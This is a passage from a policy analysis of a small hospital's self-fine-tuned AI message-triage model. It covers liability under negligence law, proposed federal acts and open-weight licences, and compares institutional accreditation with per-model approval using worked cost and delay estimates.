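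*Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025) suggested to Congress that FDA focus on how well a model predicts in representative data it has never seen, which would be simpler for small developers. Testing on unseen data would suit the sorter, but FDA would need messages from many kinds of hospital, and the 200-bed hospital's patients might still differ from those at all of them.

### Liability when the hospital is the maker

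If a purchased AI product harms a patient, the vendor may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn users, and the hospital for introducing or overseeing the product carelessly. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* divides responsibility roughly this way, with clinicians remaining responsible for their own decisions. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model does the vendor's job as well as its own. It chooses the labels, trains the adapter and decides how nurses will use the model, so no vendor shares the blame for those choices.

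American courts have generally treated hospitals as providers of care, not sellers of products, so a patient would probably sue for negligence, and the court would decide whether the hospital had acted with reasonable care. Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consider the Joint Commission's guidance, even though it is voluntary. They add that courts may take a small hospital's limited resources into account. A doctor could also cite the guidance to argue that the hospital, not the doctor, should have tested the model.

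Two federal proposals could expose hospitals to more claims. According to Baker Donelson, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product. A March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and it could treat an organisation that "substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer.

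A court could rule either way on whether the hospital counts as a developer of the message sorter. The adapter adds only about 0.1% to the model's parameters, but it turns a general-purpose model into one that decides which patients wait. That change in use matters more to a patient than the adapter's size, so the hospital should assume that it would count as a developer.

If a developer and a modifier both contributed to the harm, the draft would make each liable for all of it. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the hospital 80% at fault and the base-model developer 20%. The patient could collect the full amount from either, and the one that paid could normally try to recover the other's share. A developer facing this risk might stop releasing open-weight models or forbid medical use, which would hurt even the hospitals that test carefully.

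Open-weight licences put most of the risk on the user. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Neither licence forbids medical use, but both provide the model "as is", without promising that it suits any purpose, and disclaim liability for damage. Meta's licence for Llama 3 has similar disclaimers and also requires users to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model. A patient never agreed to the licence, so it shouldn't prevent the patient from suing Meta, but Meta could then require the hospital to cover the claim.

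Some licences also restrict medical uses. Meta's policy for Llama 3 bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, which shouldn't affect a sorter that licensed nurses supervise. Google's terms for Gemma 3 forbid automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being, and give health care as an example. The sorter could break this rule if it closed routine messages without a nurse reading them. Google states that the outputs of MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, aren't meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and it expects developers to adapt and validate the model first. Developers change these terms between versions, so the hospital should check the licence for the exact model it downloads.

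### Two designs for the message sorter

Under the first design, an accreditor certifies the institution. The 200-bed hospital tests its sorter, a named clinician signs the results, and the nurses start using the sorter. An inspector visits every two years, as in CLIA, to read the test records and watch the nurses work. Under the second design, an outside reviewer must approve each model before launch. The review could take 60 days, the limit that H.R. 8890 would set for voluntary reviews of laboratory tests.

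The hospital gets about 16 or 17 urgent messages a day, so during the 60-day wait for approval, nurses would read about 990 of them in order of arrival, even if the sorter was good. Accreditation avoids that delay, but a bad sorter could run until the next inspection, an average of one year away. If it missed 20% of urgent messages instead of 5%, it would miss about 2.5 more each day, or about 900 more over the year, unless the hospital's own monitoring caught the problem first.

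The harm from these misses depends heavily on the nurses. In the earlier example of 100 waiting messages, an urgent message was about 50th in line without a sorter, 10th if the sorter found it and 60th if the sorter missed it. A sorter that misses 5% would put the average urgent message at 12.5. One that misses 20% would put it at

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20

so even the bad sorter would get most urgent patients seen sooner, as long as the nurses finished the queue that day. If they left routine messages until the next morning, it would leave about three urgent patients waiting overnight every day. An inspector could discover this by watching an evening shift, but a reviewer who saw only the test results could not.

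Accreditation would also be cheaper. Suppose staff spend 20 hours preparing the sorter's records for a visit, and the inspector spends 4 hours on them. At $100 an hour, that is $2,400 a visit, or $1,200 a year if visits happen every two years. If an application for approval takes the hospital 80 hours to write and the reviewer 40 hours to check, each one costs $12,000. The hospital retrains the adapter every quarter, so without an approved change control plan it would need four approvals a year, costing $48,000. That is more than the roughly $37,000 it would spend on testing and monitoring. Its adapter would also always be at least two months old.

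These hours are assumptions, and an FDA submission could take many more. Either way, the hospital would have to do the testing itself. The next table compares the failures that each design would probably catch.

| Failure | Accreditation of the institution | Approval of each model |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital never tested the sorter | Yes, but perhaps two years late | Yes, before launch |
| The test used the nurses' old labels, mistakes included | Only if the inspector understands model testing | Probably |
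| The sorter works badly for older patients | Only if the inspector studies the results | Probably, if the test included enough of them |
| A retrained adapter is worse than the last one | Yes, at the next visit | Only if the change needs approval |
| Nurses leave routine messages overnight | Probably | No |
| Staff start using the sorter for the children's clinic | Probably, at the next visit | No |
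| The hospital has a second model that it told nobody about | Possibly | No |

Approval is better at catching mistakes in testing, while accreditation is better at catching mistakes in use and dealing with later changes. However, an inspector can easily miss a model. If a hospital has ten local models and the inspector picks three at random on each visit, the triage model has a 30% chance of being inspected each time. After three visits over six years, there is still a 34% chance (0.7³) that nobody has looked at it. The inspector should therefore choose models by risk, which would put the triage model first every time.

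The case for approval is that it is the only option that can stop a bad model before it affects any patient, and that it holds every hospital to the same standard. These benefits justify the delay when a model acts without a clinician, because nobody would be there to catch its mistakes.

Accreditation is the better choice for the sorter because a nurse eventually reads every message, the hospital can switch the sorter off at any time, and the worst remaining dangers come from how people use it. But the accreditor would have to examine the sorter's results, which the Joint Commission doesn't promise to do in its certification. The accreditor could also run its own test, such as the 60 unseen urgent messages described in the previous section, which would catch many hospitals whose records overstated how well their models worked.

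### Should it be left to hospitals?

No outside body approves the written rules that nurses already use to decide whom to call back first. The hospital has all the evidence about its message sorter and can act on it the same day. Outside certification would take staff time that could go into checking messages, and it might make nurses trust the sorter more than they should.

Paragon Health Institute adds that expensive oversight gives rich health systems an advantage over poor ones. It proposes that hospitals using the same AI device pool their results in a shared register, where an unusual result at one hospital would stand out. The register would work for a bought product or a shared adapter, but a model that only one hospital uses would have no other results to compare with.

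Most independent hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 didn't report testing their models reliably, which weakens the case for letting hospitals certify their own. The threat of lawsuits may not change this much, because a patient whose message waited four hours will usually assume that the nurses were busy, and will never find out that a model had marked it routine.
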